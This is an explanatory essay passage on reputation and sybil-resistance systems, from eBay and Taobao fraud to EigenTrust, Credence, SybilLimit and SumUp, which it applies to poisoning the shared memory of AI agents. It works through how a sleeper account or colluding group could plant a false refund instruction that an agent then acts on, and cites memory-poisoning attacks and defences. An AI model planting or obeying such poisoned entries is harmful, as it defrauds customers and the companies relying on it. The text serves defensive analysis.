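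One seller made 304 of these offers, lost $87.64 in total and reached a score of 598. The same account then listed parcels of undeveloped land, with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. All its feedback had been positive until then, but it received no positive feedback for any of the land sales. Brown and Morgan do not prove fraud, but their account shows how cheaply someone could enter an expensive market with an excellent record.

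Cabral and Hortaçsu's data suggest that other sellers also exploited their good reputations. Just before leaving eBay, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have cheated because they were leaving anyway, but others may have been running failing businesses, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

By 2014, specialised companies were selling reputations to sellers on Taobao, China's largest consumer marketplace. Xu, Liu and colleagues, in *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), monitored five of these services for two months and recorded 219,165 fake purchases ordered by 11,130 sellers. The seller advertises a task, and a paid worker "buys" the item, falsely confirms delivery and leaves top ratings. The seller gets the purchase money back.

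The average commission was 28 to 38 cents per purchase, and a postal tracking number for a nonexistent parcel cost another 40 to 70 cents. To imitate real customers, many tasks required workers to search for the product, look at other shops first, stay on the page for several minutes and fake a conversation with the seller. More than half of the tasks required workers to wait two to four days before confirming delivery, to match normal shipping times.

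Sellers who used these services raised their reputations at least ten times faster than other sellers. For under $100, one service offered to raise a seller's reputation in one day by an amount that would take an honest seller at least a year to earn. Xu and colleagues identified 4,109 of the shops involved and found that Taobao had penalised 89 of them, or 2.2%, though it may have caught more later. Requiring a completed purchase before each rating added only about a dollar to the price of a false rating.

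An agent's memory would be even cheaper to exploit, because an attacker can build a record without paying anyone, by contributing true but trivial entries such as office opening hours. Unless the system scores each subject separately or gives more credit for contributions that matter more, that record will also add weight to a false entry about refunds.

### Free new names and the cost to newcomers

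Sellers with bad records could drop their accounts, register again and start from zero, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Players occasionally cheat by mistake. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

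When players can't change names, the custom of cheating only against someone who broke it in the previous round keeps nearly all of them cooperating. The custom fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any cheating, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

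Friedman and Resnick call the custom that does work "paying your dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the established player sometimes cheats, and the newcomer cooperates anyway, expecting better treatment later. A player who cheats and then takes a new name therefore loses more than the cheating gained. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, then by their formula established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of these meetings. The group gets about 95% of what it would get from full cooperation.

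Established players must be clearly better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and return under new names. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to take something from newcomers and give it to established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where mistakes are rare but do happen. Honest newcomers therefore lose something because other people can start again, although they recover some of the loss once they are established.

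Relying on past trades also seems to hurt genuine newcomers. *Reputation premium and reputation management*, a study of a random quarter of Taobao's sellers, found that only established sellers earned a return on their reputation. New sellers cut their prices to attract sales and ratings, which lowered their revenue and made their businesses less likely to survive.

An entry fee could replace the bad treatment of newcomers, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person only one name per community, from an issuer that never learns which name belongs to whom. The personhood credentials proposed in 2024 work in much the same way. If everyone has such a name, newcomers no longer need to earn basic trust.

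If a company's staff can't open second accounts, whitewashing gives it little reason to distrust a new employee. On a public service, where a new account may cost a few cents, the designer faces a tradeoff in setting the starting weight. If newcomers start at 0.5, any attacker whose weight falls below 0.5 will register again. If they start near zero, the agent will ignore a new user who correctly reports that a procedure has changed.

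Dues also deter cheating only among people who want to stay. The players in Friedman and Resnick's model give up a quick gain because they expect to play many more rounds. An attacker who needs an account for one successful fraud will pay the dues as long as they cost less than the fraud brings in.

### The arithmetic of a record

Many reputation systems turn a record into a weight with a Beta score, named after the probability distribution behind it. The system keeps a total of good acts and a total of bad acts, and the score is

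good / (good + bad).

The totals start above zero so that a single act doesn't determine a newcomer's score. With starting totals of 2 good and 1 bad, a new account scores 2/3, or about 0.67.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 harmless contributions. The totals become 102 and 1, and the score is 0.99. The attacker then begins to lie. After 101 bad acts, the totals are 102 and 102 and the score is one half. Only the next bad act takes the score below one half, so each harmless act has in effect allowed one harmful act.

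A common remedy is to give older acts less weight. Each time the account acts, the system multiplies its totals of good and bad acts by 0.95 before adding the new act. Each act's influence shrinks by 5% with every later act, and the sum of the two totals levels off at 20, however long the record. After *k* bad acts in a row, an account with a long good record has a score of about 0.95 to the power *k*, which falls below one half at the fourteenth bad act.

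| Bad acts after a good record | Score without fading (100 good acts) | Score with fading (long good record) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Fading also makes honest records less durable. The latest 60 acts carry about 95% of the weight, so a busy contributor's ten years of good work count for little more than the last few months of it. If a software update made an expert's last fourteen entries outdated and the system counted them as bad, the expert would lose as much standing as a saboteur would.

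Forgetting old acts also helps attackers, because a single good act after fourteen bad ones lifts the score back above one half. An account that makes two harmless contributions for every false one can continue indefinitely. Its score settles near 0.67 without forgetting and never drops below about 0.65 with it. With or without forgetting, the score doesn't limit the total damage an account can do.

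An attacker may need far fewer than fourteen bad acts. In the example of the 2,000-person company, three false entries from fully trusted accounts were enough to win the vote on refunds. Suppose one account with 100 good acts writes all three, and the system recognises each as bad immediately. Without fading, the account's weight is still 0.96, so its entries, with a similarity of 0.90, score about 0.87 and outrank honest entries that score 0.80. With fading, they score 0.77 and rank just below the honest entries. In both cases, the score falls only after somebody recognises the entries as false, and by then the agent may already have changed the bank account.

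### Track records in agent memory

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies a Beta score to a memory that several AI tools share on one user's computer. The accounts are software agents rather than people, but the score works the same way. In the evaluation, each agent starts at 2 good and 1 bad. It gains trust from writes consistent with the memory's contents and from memories that prove useful when recalled. It loses trust for contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

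Bhardwaj simulated 200 operations per agent. Honest agents finished at 0.945, and an agent that wrote poisoned content throughout finished at 0.048. A "sleeper" agent, which behaved normally for 100 operations before turning bad, fell from 0.902 to 0.249 and so lost permission to write.

Counting every act equally would not produce these results. One hundred good acts would have raised the sleeper's score to 0.99, and a hundred bad ones would then have lowered it to 0.50, well above the cut-off. The reported scores would fit a rule that adds about 0.07 to the good total for each normal operation and about 0.27 to the bad total for each contradictory one, but Bhardwaj doesn't state such a rule. Under such a rule, the sleeper could make about 77 contradictory writes before being blocked. Elsewhere the paper gives a different formula, in which each new act matters less as the record grows. After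 100 acts, a bad one would count only half as much as for a new agent, which favours the sleeper.

The system also stores each entry with the trust score its author had when writing it, so the sleeper's first false entry would have a score of about 0.9. The system doesn't yet use these scores to rank entries.

To recognise a bad act, SuperLocalMemory mostly needs an existing entry that the act contradicts. A false statement about a subject the memory doesn't yet cover would contradict nothing and could count as a consistent write. If an honest colleague later corrected it, the correction would be the contradictory entry, and the colleague might become less trusted. The simulation avoids this problem because its bad agents write content that the system can recognise as bad.

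*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for groups of agents that have both private and shared memories. The defence gives every entry its own trust value between 0 and 1. After each task, the trust of every entry the agents used rises by 0.03 if the task succeeded and falls by 0.05 if it failed. Distrust of the agent that wrote an entry makes up only 2% of the entry's risk score, while evidence about where the entry came from and how it spread makes up 44%. The defence uses these values to decide whether to store an entry, retrieve it or move it into shared memory.

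Xiong and colleagues tested groups of eight agents, three of them controlled by the attacker. On multiple-choice questions under the MINJA attack, the defence raised the share of tasks answered correctly by the benchmark's standard from 47% to 90% with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and from 22% to 56% with gemma-4-31B. It helped much less in a test with 50 agents, where the share of honest agents' outputs that drew on poisoned memory and failed fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%.

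In these tests, the defence used the benchmark's own answer key to determine whether a task had succeeded. Xiong and colleagues measured how much this mattered on tasks adapted from AppWorld, another benchmark. With gemma-4-31B, the success rate was 88.4% under the full defence and 67.7% when the researchers removed the information about which answers were correct. Undefended agents reached 24.1% in a separate set of runs, so the checks on an entry's source and wording account for much of the improvement. The record of outcomes adds about 20 points, but only if someone supplies the right answers.

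It is also hard to tell which entries caused a result. If an agent retrieves five entries and succeeds, all five gain trust, including any false ones it ignored. A success adds 0.03 and a failure subtracts 0.05, so an entry gains trust over time if the agent succeeds in more than five-eighths of the tasks for which it retrieves that entry. A false entry could therefore become more trusted if the agent often retrieves it alongside good ones but rarely follows it.

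A company would have to replace the answer key with signals from ordinary work, such as users' ratings, corrections or completed tasks. The false refund instruction would look good on most of these signals. The agent would answer the email, change the bank account and close the case, and the person who sent the email would be satisfied. The failure would appear only when the real customer asked where the money was, perhaps weeks later. Someone would then have to trace the payment back to the entry that caused it. Until then, every fraudulent refund would count as a success and raise the entry's trust.

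## File sharing: EigenTrust, Credence and trust passed from peer to peer

On eBay, a rating from a new account counted as much as one from a trader with thousands of sales. Researchers working on file-sharing networks in the early 2000s tried to fix this with trust propagation, which gives an account weight when already trusted accounts vouch for it. In these networks, users' computers, called peers, send files directly to one another, and no central authority checks that a file matches its name.

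### Polluted songs on KaZaA

KaZaA was the most popular file-sharing network in 2004, with more than three million active users on a typical day. Record companies wanted those users to give up, so they hired firms such as Overpeer to fill the network with damaged copies of new songs. A typical copy had tens of seconds of white noise in the middle. People who downloaded one often left it in their shared folder, where others downloaded it.

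In *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2005) searched nearly the whole network for seven recent hit songs and found between 8,000 and 49,000 versions of each. Their software marked a version as polluted if it wouldn't play or if its length differed from the CD's by more than 10%. Depending on the song, 19% to 77% of copies were polluted. The researchers also listened to the versions marked clean for two of the songs and found that 7% to 8% of those were bad too, so the true figures are probably somewhat higher. For three of five older hits, less than 2% of copies were polluted.

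KaZaA let users rate files, but only 1% to 2% of copies had a rating. A good rating was informative for some songs, such as "Toxic", where 2% of well-rated copies were polluted, compared with 52% of all copies. For "My Band" the figures were 52% and 77%, so a good rating was little help. Liang and colleagues conclude that the pollution companies rated their own decoys and released new versions before users could vote the old ones down. An attacker could similarly evade votes in a shared memory by rewording a false entry each time someone flags it.

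### How EigenTrust computes trust

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina argued that a network should identify malicious peers instead of bad files, because a malicious peer can make any number of bad files. Their method, EigenTrust, gives each peer a single network-wide trust score.

Each peer first gives every peer it has downloaded from a local score, which is the number of good downloads minus the number of bad ones. Suppose Ana has received eight good files and two bad ones from Ben, two good ones from Cleo, and one good and four bad ones from Dev. Her local scores are 6 for Ben, 2 for Cleo and −3 for Dev.

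EigenTrust then normalises these scores by setting negative ones to zero and dividing the rest by their total. Ana's trust becomes 0.75 for Ben, 0.25 for Cleo and 0 for Dev. Without this step, a malicious peer could give its friends arbitrarily high scores. But normalising loses information. Dev now gets the same score as a stranger, and a user who has had only one good download gives all their trust to whoever supplied it.

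Next, Ana takes account of other people's opinions, weighted by her trust in them. If Ben gives 0.4 of his trust to Eli and Cleo gives Eli 0.8 of hers, Ana's trust in Eli is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5, although she has never downloaded anything from him. Repeating the step brings in friends of friends, and after enough rounds every peer arrives at the same list of scores. The full calculation is

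t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t is the list of all peers' scores, which add up to 1, and C is the table of their normalised opinions. The product Cᵀt lists the trust each peer receives from the others, weighted by their scores. The list p divides a fixed amount of trust among the pre-trusted peers, a few accounts that the operator trusts from the start, such as those of the network's designers. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of all trust that returns to them in each round. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

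A peer's score is the share of time a hypothetical visitor would spend there while moving from peer to peer. At each step, the visitor jumps back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a, and otherwise chooses the next peer according to the current peer's opinions.

Kamvar and colleagues used the scores to choose where to download from. Always picking the highest-scoring peer meant that one peer handled nearly every download it could supply, so they made the chance of choosing a peer proportional to its score. They also reserved a 10% chance for choosing a peer with a score of zero, because newcomers could otherwise never earn trust.

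A shared memory could use the same method by treating an entry that helped a colleague as a good download from its contributor. The operator could compute the scores on its own server. EigenTrust had no such server, so several peers calculated each score and took a majority vote.

### Groups that praise each other and groups that behave well

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks, each with three pre-trusted peers. In one test, malicious peers served only bad files and gave one another high scores. When they made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. The high scores they gave one another had little effect because the group received hardly any trust from outside. Honest users caused most of the bad downloads that remained with EigenTrust, because the simulation had them serve a bad file by mistake 5% of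 the time.

In a network with 53 honest peers and 20 malicious ones, the attackers did the most damage when they served good files half the time. At that rate, 28% of all downloads were bad.

Attackers could also split into two groups, with spies that served only good files and passed all the trust they earned to accomplices that served only bad ones. These attackers caused 5,000 bad downloads while providing about 400 good uploads, whereas the mixed strategy needed more than 1,000 good uploads to cause as many bad downloads. The spy tests used 40 malicious peers instead of 20, which may explain part of the difference. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) also report that EigenTrust resists three natural attacks by malicious groups but performs poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious peer.

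Spies succeed because EigenTrust assumes that people who supply good files also give honest opinions. A spy's own record stays perfect, so a system has to hold it responsible for the accounts it recommends. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, describe an invite-only scheme that does this, called Trust by Association. Part of each member's score is the average score of the people they invited, so inviting an account that turns bad lowers the inviter's own score.

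An attacker can also exploit the 10% of downloads that EigenTrust sets aside for unknown peers. The attacker creates thousands of accounts and abandons each one after it serves a single bad file. These accounts can take over nearly all of the reserved downloads, so honest newcomers almost never get a chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new account solve a puzzle that a computer can't, but the market in cheap accounts has since weakened this defence.

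The EigenTrust paper also describes an attack that the algorithm doesn't address. A peer serves a virus once in every hundred requests and a clean file otherwise. After a hundred downloads its local score would be 98, which looks excellent. A file-sharing network may tolerate an occasional bad song, but a single false instruction could cause the support agent in the refund example to lose a customer's money.

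### How much trust leaks to an attacker

The formula also gives the amount of trust an attacker's group can accumulate. Let T be the group's share of all trust, and let f be the share of honest peers' outgoing trust that goes to the group, weighting each honest peer by its score. Assume that the group contains no pre-trusted peers and that its members pass trust only to each other.

In each round, the group receives f(1 − T) from honest peers and keeps the T it already had. The rule multiplies both amounts by 1 − a, because the rest of the trust goes back to the pre-trusted peers. Once the scores have settled,

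T = (1 − a)(f(1 − T) + T).

Solving for T gives

T = (1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f).

Kamvar and colleagues don't give a value for a. PageRank, Google's similar method for ranking web pages, usually uses 0.15. With that value, a group that attracts 1% of honest trust ends up with 5.4% of all trust. The imaginary visitor stays in the group for about 6.7 steps per visit on average, because it can leave only by jumping back to a pre-trusted peer.

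| Share of honest trust pointing at the group | Group's share of all trust, a = 0.05 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 22.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 36.2% | 9.1% |

Increasing a reduces the leak, but it also makes the scores depend more on the experience of a few pre-trusted peers. Someone whose work those peers and their contacts have never used will have a low score, however good the work is.

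The number of accounts doesn't appear in the formula, so if honest people's opinions stay the same, an attacker who spreads the group over a thousand accounts gets the same total as one who uses twenty. More accounts can still help indirectly, because each one can do harmless work and earn trust from honest people, which raises f.

In the company of 2,000, an attacker with 20 accounts could reach f = 1% by contributing as usefully as everyone else. If the 20 accounts then give good ratings only to each other, they end up with 5.4% of all trust, or about 0.27% each. The other 1,980 accounts average 0.048%. An agent that ranks entries by similarity multiplied by trust would give an entry from one of the attacker's accounts more than five times the weight of an equally similar entry from an average honest colleague.

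The attacker's group has the greatest advantage on a narrow subject. If three employees with average scores wrote the honest entries about refunds, their combined trust is about 0.14%, and the attacker's group has nearly forty times as much. Separate scores for each subject would reduce this advantage, but each score would be based on fewer ratings.

### What depends on the pre-trusted peers

The limit on the attacker's share exists only because trust keeps returning to the pre-trusted peers. If a were zero, the formula would give T = 1 for any f above zero. Trust would flow into the group and never leave, so the group would end up with all of it.

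It also matters where the returning trust goes. The original PageRank spreads it over everyone, which rewards people for creating accounts. If q is the share of returning trust that goes to the attacker's group, the formula becomes

T = ((1 − a)f + aq) / (a + (1 − a)f).

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 fake accounts to a network of 2,000 honest ones, and returning trust is split equally among all 3,000. Then q is one third, and with a = 0.15 and f = 1%, the fake accounts end up with 37% of all trust. EigenTrust avoids this by sending returning trust only to named accounts, which an attacker can't create by registering.

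However, the attacker can try to hijack a pre-trusted account. If there are three and the attacker takes over one, q is again one third and the group's share is again 37%. Raising a to 0.5 lowers the share only to 34%, because more trust then flows through the stolen account. With ten pre-trusted accounts and a = 0.15, losing one gives the attacker a 15% share, but the operator has more accounts to protect.

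Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted peer must belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few such peers but leave how to choose them to later research. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in their *Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, warn that a compromised pre-trusted account can do significant damage before anyone identifies it. They recommend manual audits and checks on whether such accounts behave as expected. They also note that EigenTrust gives a year-old vote as much weight as a new one.

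Chiluka, Andrade and colleagues (2012), in *Personalizing EigenTrust in the Face of Communities and Centrality Attack*, found that EigenTrust is also vulnerable when a network divides into communities. A company could easily have this problem if all the pre-trusted accounts belong to head office, because little trust will reach a branch whose staff mostly use each other's entries.

For *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (2006), researchers logged every file transfer on Maze, a real network, for a month and looked for users who were working together to cheat. They found these users difficult to detect when they applied EigenTrust to the log.

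### Credence: trusting people who vote as you do

*Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (Walsh and Sirer, 2006) describes Credence, which let users vote on whether a file matched its description. Each user's software weighted other people's votes by how often they had agreed with that user's own. Supplying good files didn't give a voter more weight, so a spy couldn't gain influence that way. Credence also had no pre-trusted accounts to hijack, because each user's trust started from their own votes. Hoffman and colleagues cite a general result that no useful score treating all accounts alike can be sybil-proof, but this doesn't apply to scores computed from one user's viewpoint, as Credence's were.

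To compare two users, Credence takes the files both have voted on. Let x be the share that the first user voted up, y the share that the second user voted up, and m the share that both voted up. The weight is the correlation

θ = (m − xy) / √(x(1 − x)y(1 − y)).

The product xy is how often two people would both vote a file up if their votes were unrelated. Suppose they have voted on the same ten files, each voted up five, and four files got up votes from both. Then x and y are 0.5, m is 0.4 and θ is 0.6. θ is 1 for two people who always agree and −1 for two who always disagree. Credence reverses the votes of people with a negative weight, so someone who consistently lies still provides useful information.

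Credence adds up the weighted votes on a file. If users with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 vote it up and one with a weight of 0.9 votes it down, the file gets a slightly negative score. It ignores voters whose correlation is too uncertain.

The formula divides by zero when someone has only voted up or only voted down. In that case Credence counts how often the two people agree and assigns a weight of up to 0.75. This helps newcomers, but it also lets an attacker get a substantial weight just by voting up files that everyone likes.

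Many pairs of users have no votes in common, so Credence also passes trust along chains. If Ana's weight for Ben is 0.8 and Ben's weight for Cleo is 0.6, Ana can give Cleo's votes a weight of 0.48, the product of the two. The software uses the chain with the largest product. Ben could lie about his weight for Cleo, so Walsh and Sirer proposed that Ana's software check his calculation against the signed votes behind it, but the released version didn't include this check.

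### What happened when people used it

Walsh and Sirer released Credence in March 2005 as an extension to a program for Gnutella, another file-sharing network. Over nine months they collected 39,761 votes from more than 1,200 users. They ran typical searches on Gnutella and used the votes to calculate what Credence would have shown users in the main group of like-minded voters. It would have identified 246 of the 328 decoys, or 75%. Apparently nobody had voted on the other 82.

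Credence missed only rare decoys. It caught every decoy that three or more peers were offering, because common decoys annoyed enough people to attract votes. Most of the attacks were crude, though, such as advertisements that a few peers offered under many different names. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Credence would handle one carefully written lie that few people see.

Of the 35,690 files with any votes, 94% had exactly one, so a single voter often decided a file's score. New users had to vote on files before the system helped them. Users with no correlation to anyone else had cast fewer than five votes on average, compared with 82 for the rest. Entries in a company's memory may attract even fewer votes, and two employees in different departments may never vote on the same entry.

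Walsh and Sirer also found that sharing a file was a poor sign of approval. Among 123 users who had voted on some of the files they shared, 72% were sharing at least one file they had voted against. Repeated use of a memory entry may be an equally poor sign of approval.

### Copying honest votes

In the strongest attack that Walsh and Sirer explored, the attacker votes honestly on many unimportant files and then lies about a few important ones. They call this whitewashing, although the attacker keeps the same account throughout.

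Suppose an honest user has voted 50 files up and 50 down. The attacker can copy all 100 votes, because Credence sends votes around the network, and get a weight of 1. The attacker then votes up decoys. Each time the honest user downloads a decoy and votes it down, the correlation falls. After k such downvotes, it is 50/(50 + k).

| Lies the user has discovered | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
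| 1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.50 |

The weight doesn't fall until the user has judged the same file. People most need other users' votes on files they haven't tried, where they have no vote of their own to compare. In a company, an employee who has never handled a refund would have no reason to give less weight to the attacker's vote for a false entry about refunds.

Copying votes also takes less effort than the strategies that worked against EigenTrust, where attackers had to supply good files. The attacker can copy the same 100 votes with all 20 accounts, and each gets a weight of 1. The group's total influence on a file therefore grows with the number of accounts, while under EigenTrust it stays the same if honest peers' opinions don't change. To limit this, Credence separately requires every account to have a certificate from a central authority. Getting one at first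 required downloading a large file, and later solving a cryptographic puzzle.

Walsh and Sirer argue that the attack partly defeats itself. The attacker has to give the network many honest votes, users' different histories make it hard to know which files to vote on, and independent attackers may cancel each other out. These points are reasonable for a network where most of the harm comes from wasted downloads, but much weaker in a company, where one lie may be enough to do the damage and everyone can see which entries are undisputed.

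## Social graphs: limiting fake accounts by their links to real people

An attacker can use software to copy other people's votes or supply good files from any number of accounts, but winning the trust of many real people who know each other is much harder. Some systems therefore judge an account by who vouches for it instead of by what it has contributed. They treat accounts as points in a network, called a social graph, and link two accounts when their owners trust each other.

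### Why the score has to start from someone

A reputation function takes a graph of who trusts whom and gives every account a score. It is sybil-proof if nobody can gain by adding accounts of their own, however they link those accounts together. It is symmetric if an account's score depends only on its position in the graph and not on its name, as in the original PageRank. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function is sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that rank everyone equally.

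An attacker can defeat a symmetric function by copying the graph. Suppose Ben outranks Ana in a network of 2,000 people. Ana registers 2,000 new accounts and links them to each other exactly as the real accounts are linked. Ben's copy has the same position among the new accounts as Ben has among the real ones, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. Ana now controls an account that ranks level with Ben, although no real person trusts it. At ten cents an account, the average price of a British phone verification, the 2,000 accounts would cost her $200.

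A function can avoid this by treating one account differently from the rest. For example, it can start from one trusted account and score each of the others by the largest flow of trust that can reach it, with a limit on how much trust each link can carry. If other people's links to Ana can carry a total of 3, none of her accounts can score above 3, because trust can reach them only over those links. Her copy of the network would score zero.

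However, this limits only how high any one of Ana's accounts can score. The function calculates the flow to each account separately, so she could give a hundred accounts a score of 3 each. Tran, Min and colleagues point out in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009) that such accounts can together cast many false votes.

*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) calculates a person's net earnings by adding up what all their accounts earn and subtracting what the accounts cost. In its example, each account has an equal chance of winning a prize of 10, an account costs 0.1, and other people hold three accounts. One account nets 2.4 on average and two net 3.8. By the same formula, the best number is 14, which nets about 6.8. A second account would stop being worthwhile only if accounts cost at least 1.5 each. Defences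 based on social graphs similarly try to make extra accounts harder to get, by requiring trust from real people.

### Random walks and attack edges

In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) use the term "attack edge" for a link between an honest account and one the attacker controls. The attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but each attack edge requires a real person to trust one of them, so only a few links connect the fake accounts to honest ones, however many fakes there are.

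A random walk starts at an honest account and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen link. If there are n honest accounts and g attack edges (links between honest and fake accounts), the chance that a walk of w steps crosses an attack edge is on average at most gw/n. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and ten steps, this bound is 1%.

In SybilGuard, each account randomly pairs each incoming link with an outgoing link and keeps those pairings for every walk. Two walks that arrive over the same link therefore follow the same path from then on. To check a newcomer, an honest user compares their own walk with the newcomer's and accepts the newcomer if the two meet. Long walks by honest users usually meet.

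A fake account's walk must cross an attack edge before it can meet an honest user's walk. Walks that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path and differ only in how many steps they have left. Because the accounts along that path register one newcomer for each possible number of steps, each attack edge can admit at most w fakes. In a simulated network of a million users, w was about 2,000.

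Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced this to about ten in *SybilLimit* (2008). Each user makes thousands of short walks, and the system compares only the last link of each. Suppose each user makes r walks. In each of the r rounds, the attacker's walks can end on at most w honest links per attack edge, which gives rgw endings in all. An honest user's r endings fall evenly over the network's m links, which count once in each direction, so the average number of matches is at most

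r × rgw / 2m.

For honest users to find each other, r must be proportional to the square root of m. This makes r²/m constant, so the size of the network cancels out and the number of matches is proportional to gw. SybilLimit also caps how many newcomers each of the user's last links can admit, in case some of the user's own walks have reached fake accounts.

The number of fakes accepted per attack edge then grows only with the logarithm of n, provided that g stays well below n/log n. In simulated attacks on real networks, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge on the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and about 20 in a network of researchers linked by joint papers. Yu and colleagues prove that no method based only on how walks spread can reduce this number to zero, because an attacker can attach a few fakes to each attack edge and the graph will still look like an ordinary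 social network.

Ten fakes per attack edge is a good result if the aim is to keep fakes in the minority among a million users. But the refund fraud took only three false entries, so a single attack edge could let in more fake accounts than the attacker needs.

### One vote per attack edge

SumUp, a system by Tran and colleagues, limits votes instead of accounts. A trusted vote collector finds paths through the graph to the people who have voted on an item. Each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link along its path, and a vote without a free path doesn't count. If every link has a capacity of 1, the attacker gets at most one vote per attack edge, but a collector with two links can count only two votes.

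SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out tickets, and each recipient keeps one and divides the rest among their contacts farther from the collector. A link's capacity is the number of tickets sent along it plus one, except for the collector's own links, where nothing is added.

Suppose the collector has six tickets and trusts Ana and Ben. Ana trusts Cleo and Dev, and Ben trusts Eli and Fay. Fay has been fooled into trusting Mal, who controls 20 fake accounts. Cleo, Dev and Eli vote against a false entry, and all of Mal's fake accounts vote for it.

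| Link | Tickets | Capacity | Votes carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector to Ana | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Collector to Ben | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ana to Cleo | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana to Dev | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben to Eli | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben to Fay | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fay to Mal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The honest side wins by 3 to 1, and adding another thousand accounts would get Mal no more votes. If Mal hijacks Ben's account, however, the attack edge becomes the collector's own link to Ben, which can carry three votes. Mal can fill that link with fake votes and block Eli's vote, so the false entry wins by 3 to 2.

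Tran and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but treat it as rare, because in a large network few attack edges lie near a randomly chosen collector. In tests, they added 100 attack edges at random to networks including YouTube's, with 446,000 users. On average, the attacker got about one vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of honest users voted. SumUp counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. They also applied SumUp to past votes on Digg, a site where users voted on news stories, and found hundreds of suspicious articles among those Digg had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, they judged that at least half of the suspicious articles showed strong evidence of fake voting.

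The cap applies to each item separately, so an attacker with 100 attack edges can cast about 100 false votes on every item. Once someone recognises a vote as false, the collector can report it as malicious, and SumUp adds a penalty to every link on the vote's path. Links with high penalties get fewer tickets and are eventually removed, which reduces the number of false votes over time. Good votes earn no credit, so attackers can't build up influence by voting honestly on unimportant items, as they can in Credence.

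### Honest people live in clusters

SybilGuard and SybilLimit assume that the honest part of the graph is fast mixing, which means that a short random walk is about equally likely to end on any link, wherever it began. In a network of a million people, a short walk is ten or twenty steps. Without fast mixing, walks by honest users in different parts of the network may not meet.

When Yu and colleagues tested SybilLimit on real networks, walks of 10 to 15 steps were long enough, but they had first removed accounts with fewer than five links. *SoK* (2013), a review of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, reports that removing such accounts excluded 36% of users from a sample of Facebook and 86% from a network based on Wikipedia's edit history. SybilLimit in effect treats these users as fakes, and they are likely to include many newcomers.

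Honest people also form communities that have few links to each other. Viswanath and colleagues (2010), whose work Alvisi and colleagues discuss, found that SybilGuard, SybilLimit and similar methods in effect identify the community around the trusted starting point. If a company's Leeds office has only a few links to its London office, a method that starts in London may be unable to distinguish Leeds staff from a cluster of fake accounts. An attacker who knows this can build a cluster that looks like another office.

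Alvisi and colleagues therefore propose the more modest goal of giving each user a ranked list of trustworthy accounts within their own community. Their preferred method uses random walks that keep returning to that user, and divides the number of visits to each account by the account's number of links so that well-connected fakes gain no advantage. They tested it on the Facebook sample with an attacker who copied the whole graph, much as in Cheng and Friedman's argument, and then sent friend requests to real users. With 5% of requests accepted, the method performed about as well as SybilLimit did with 1%. But limiting a shared memory to a list of nearby colleagues would defeat much of its purpose, such as letting people in Leeds learn from people in London.

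### What real fake accounts did

These methods also assume that attackers can get only a few links to real people. Alvisi and colleagues report that real users accept fake accounts as friends much more often than the methods' designers expected.

The clearest evidence Alvisi and colleagues cite is a 2011 study by Zhi Yang and colleagues of fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network. Most of the fakes had no links to other fakes and many links to real users, instead of forming large clusters joined to real users by a few links. Alvisi and colleagues simulated this pattern on their Facebook sample and measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random fake one. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. SybilLimit did so 45% of the time and SybilGuard 44%, while the other three methods ranged from 34% to 49%. Alvisi and colleagues' own preferred method did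 so 37% of the time.

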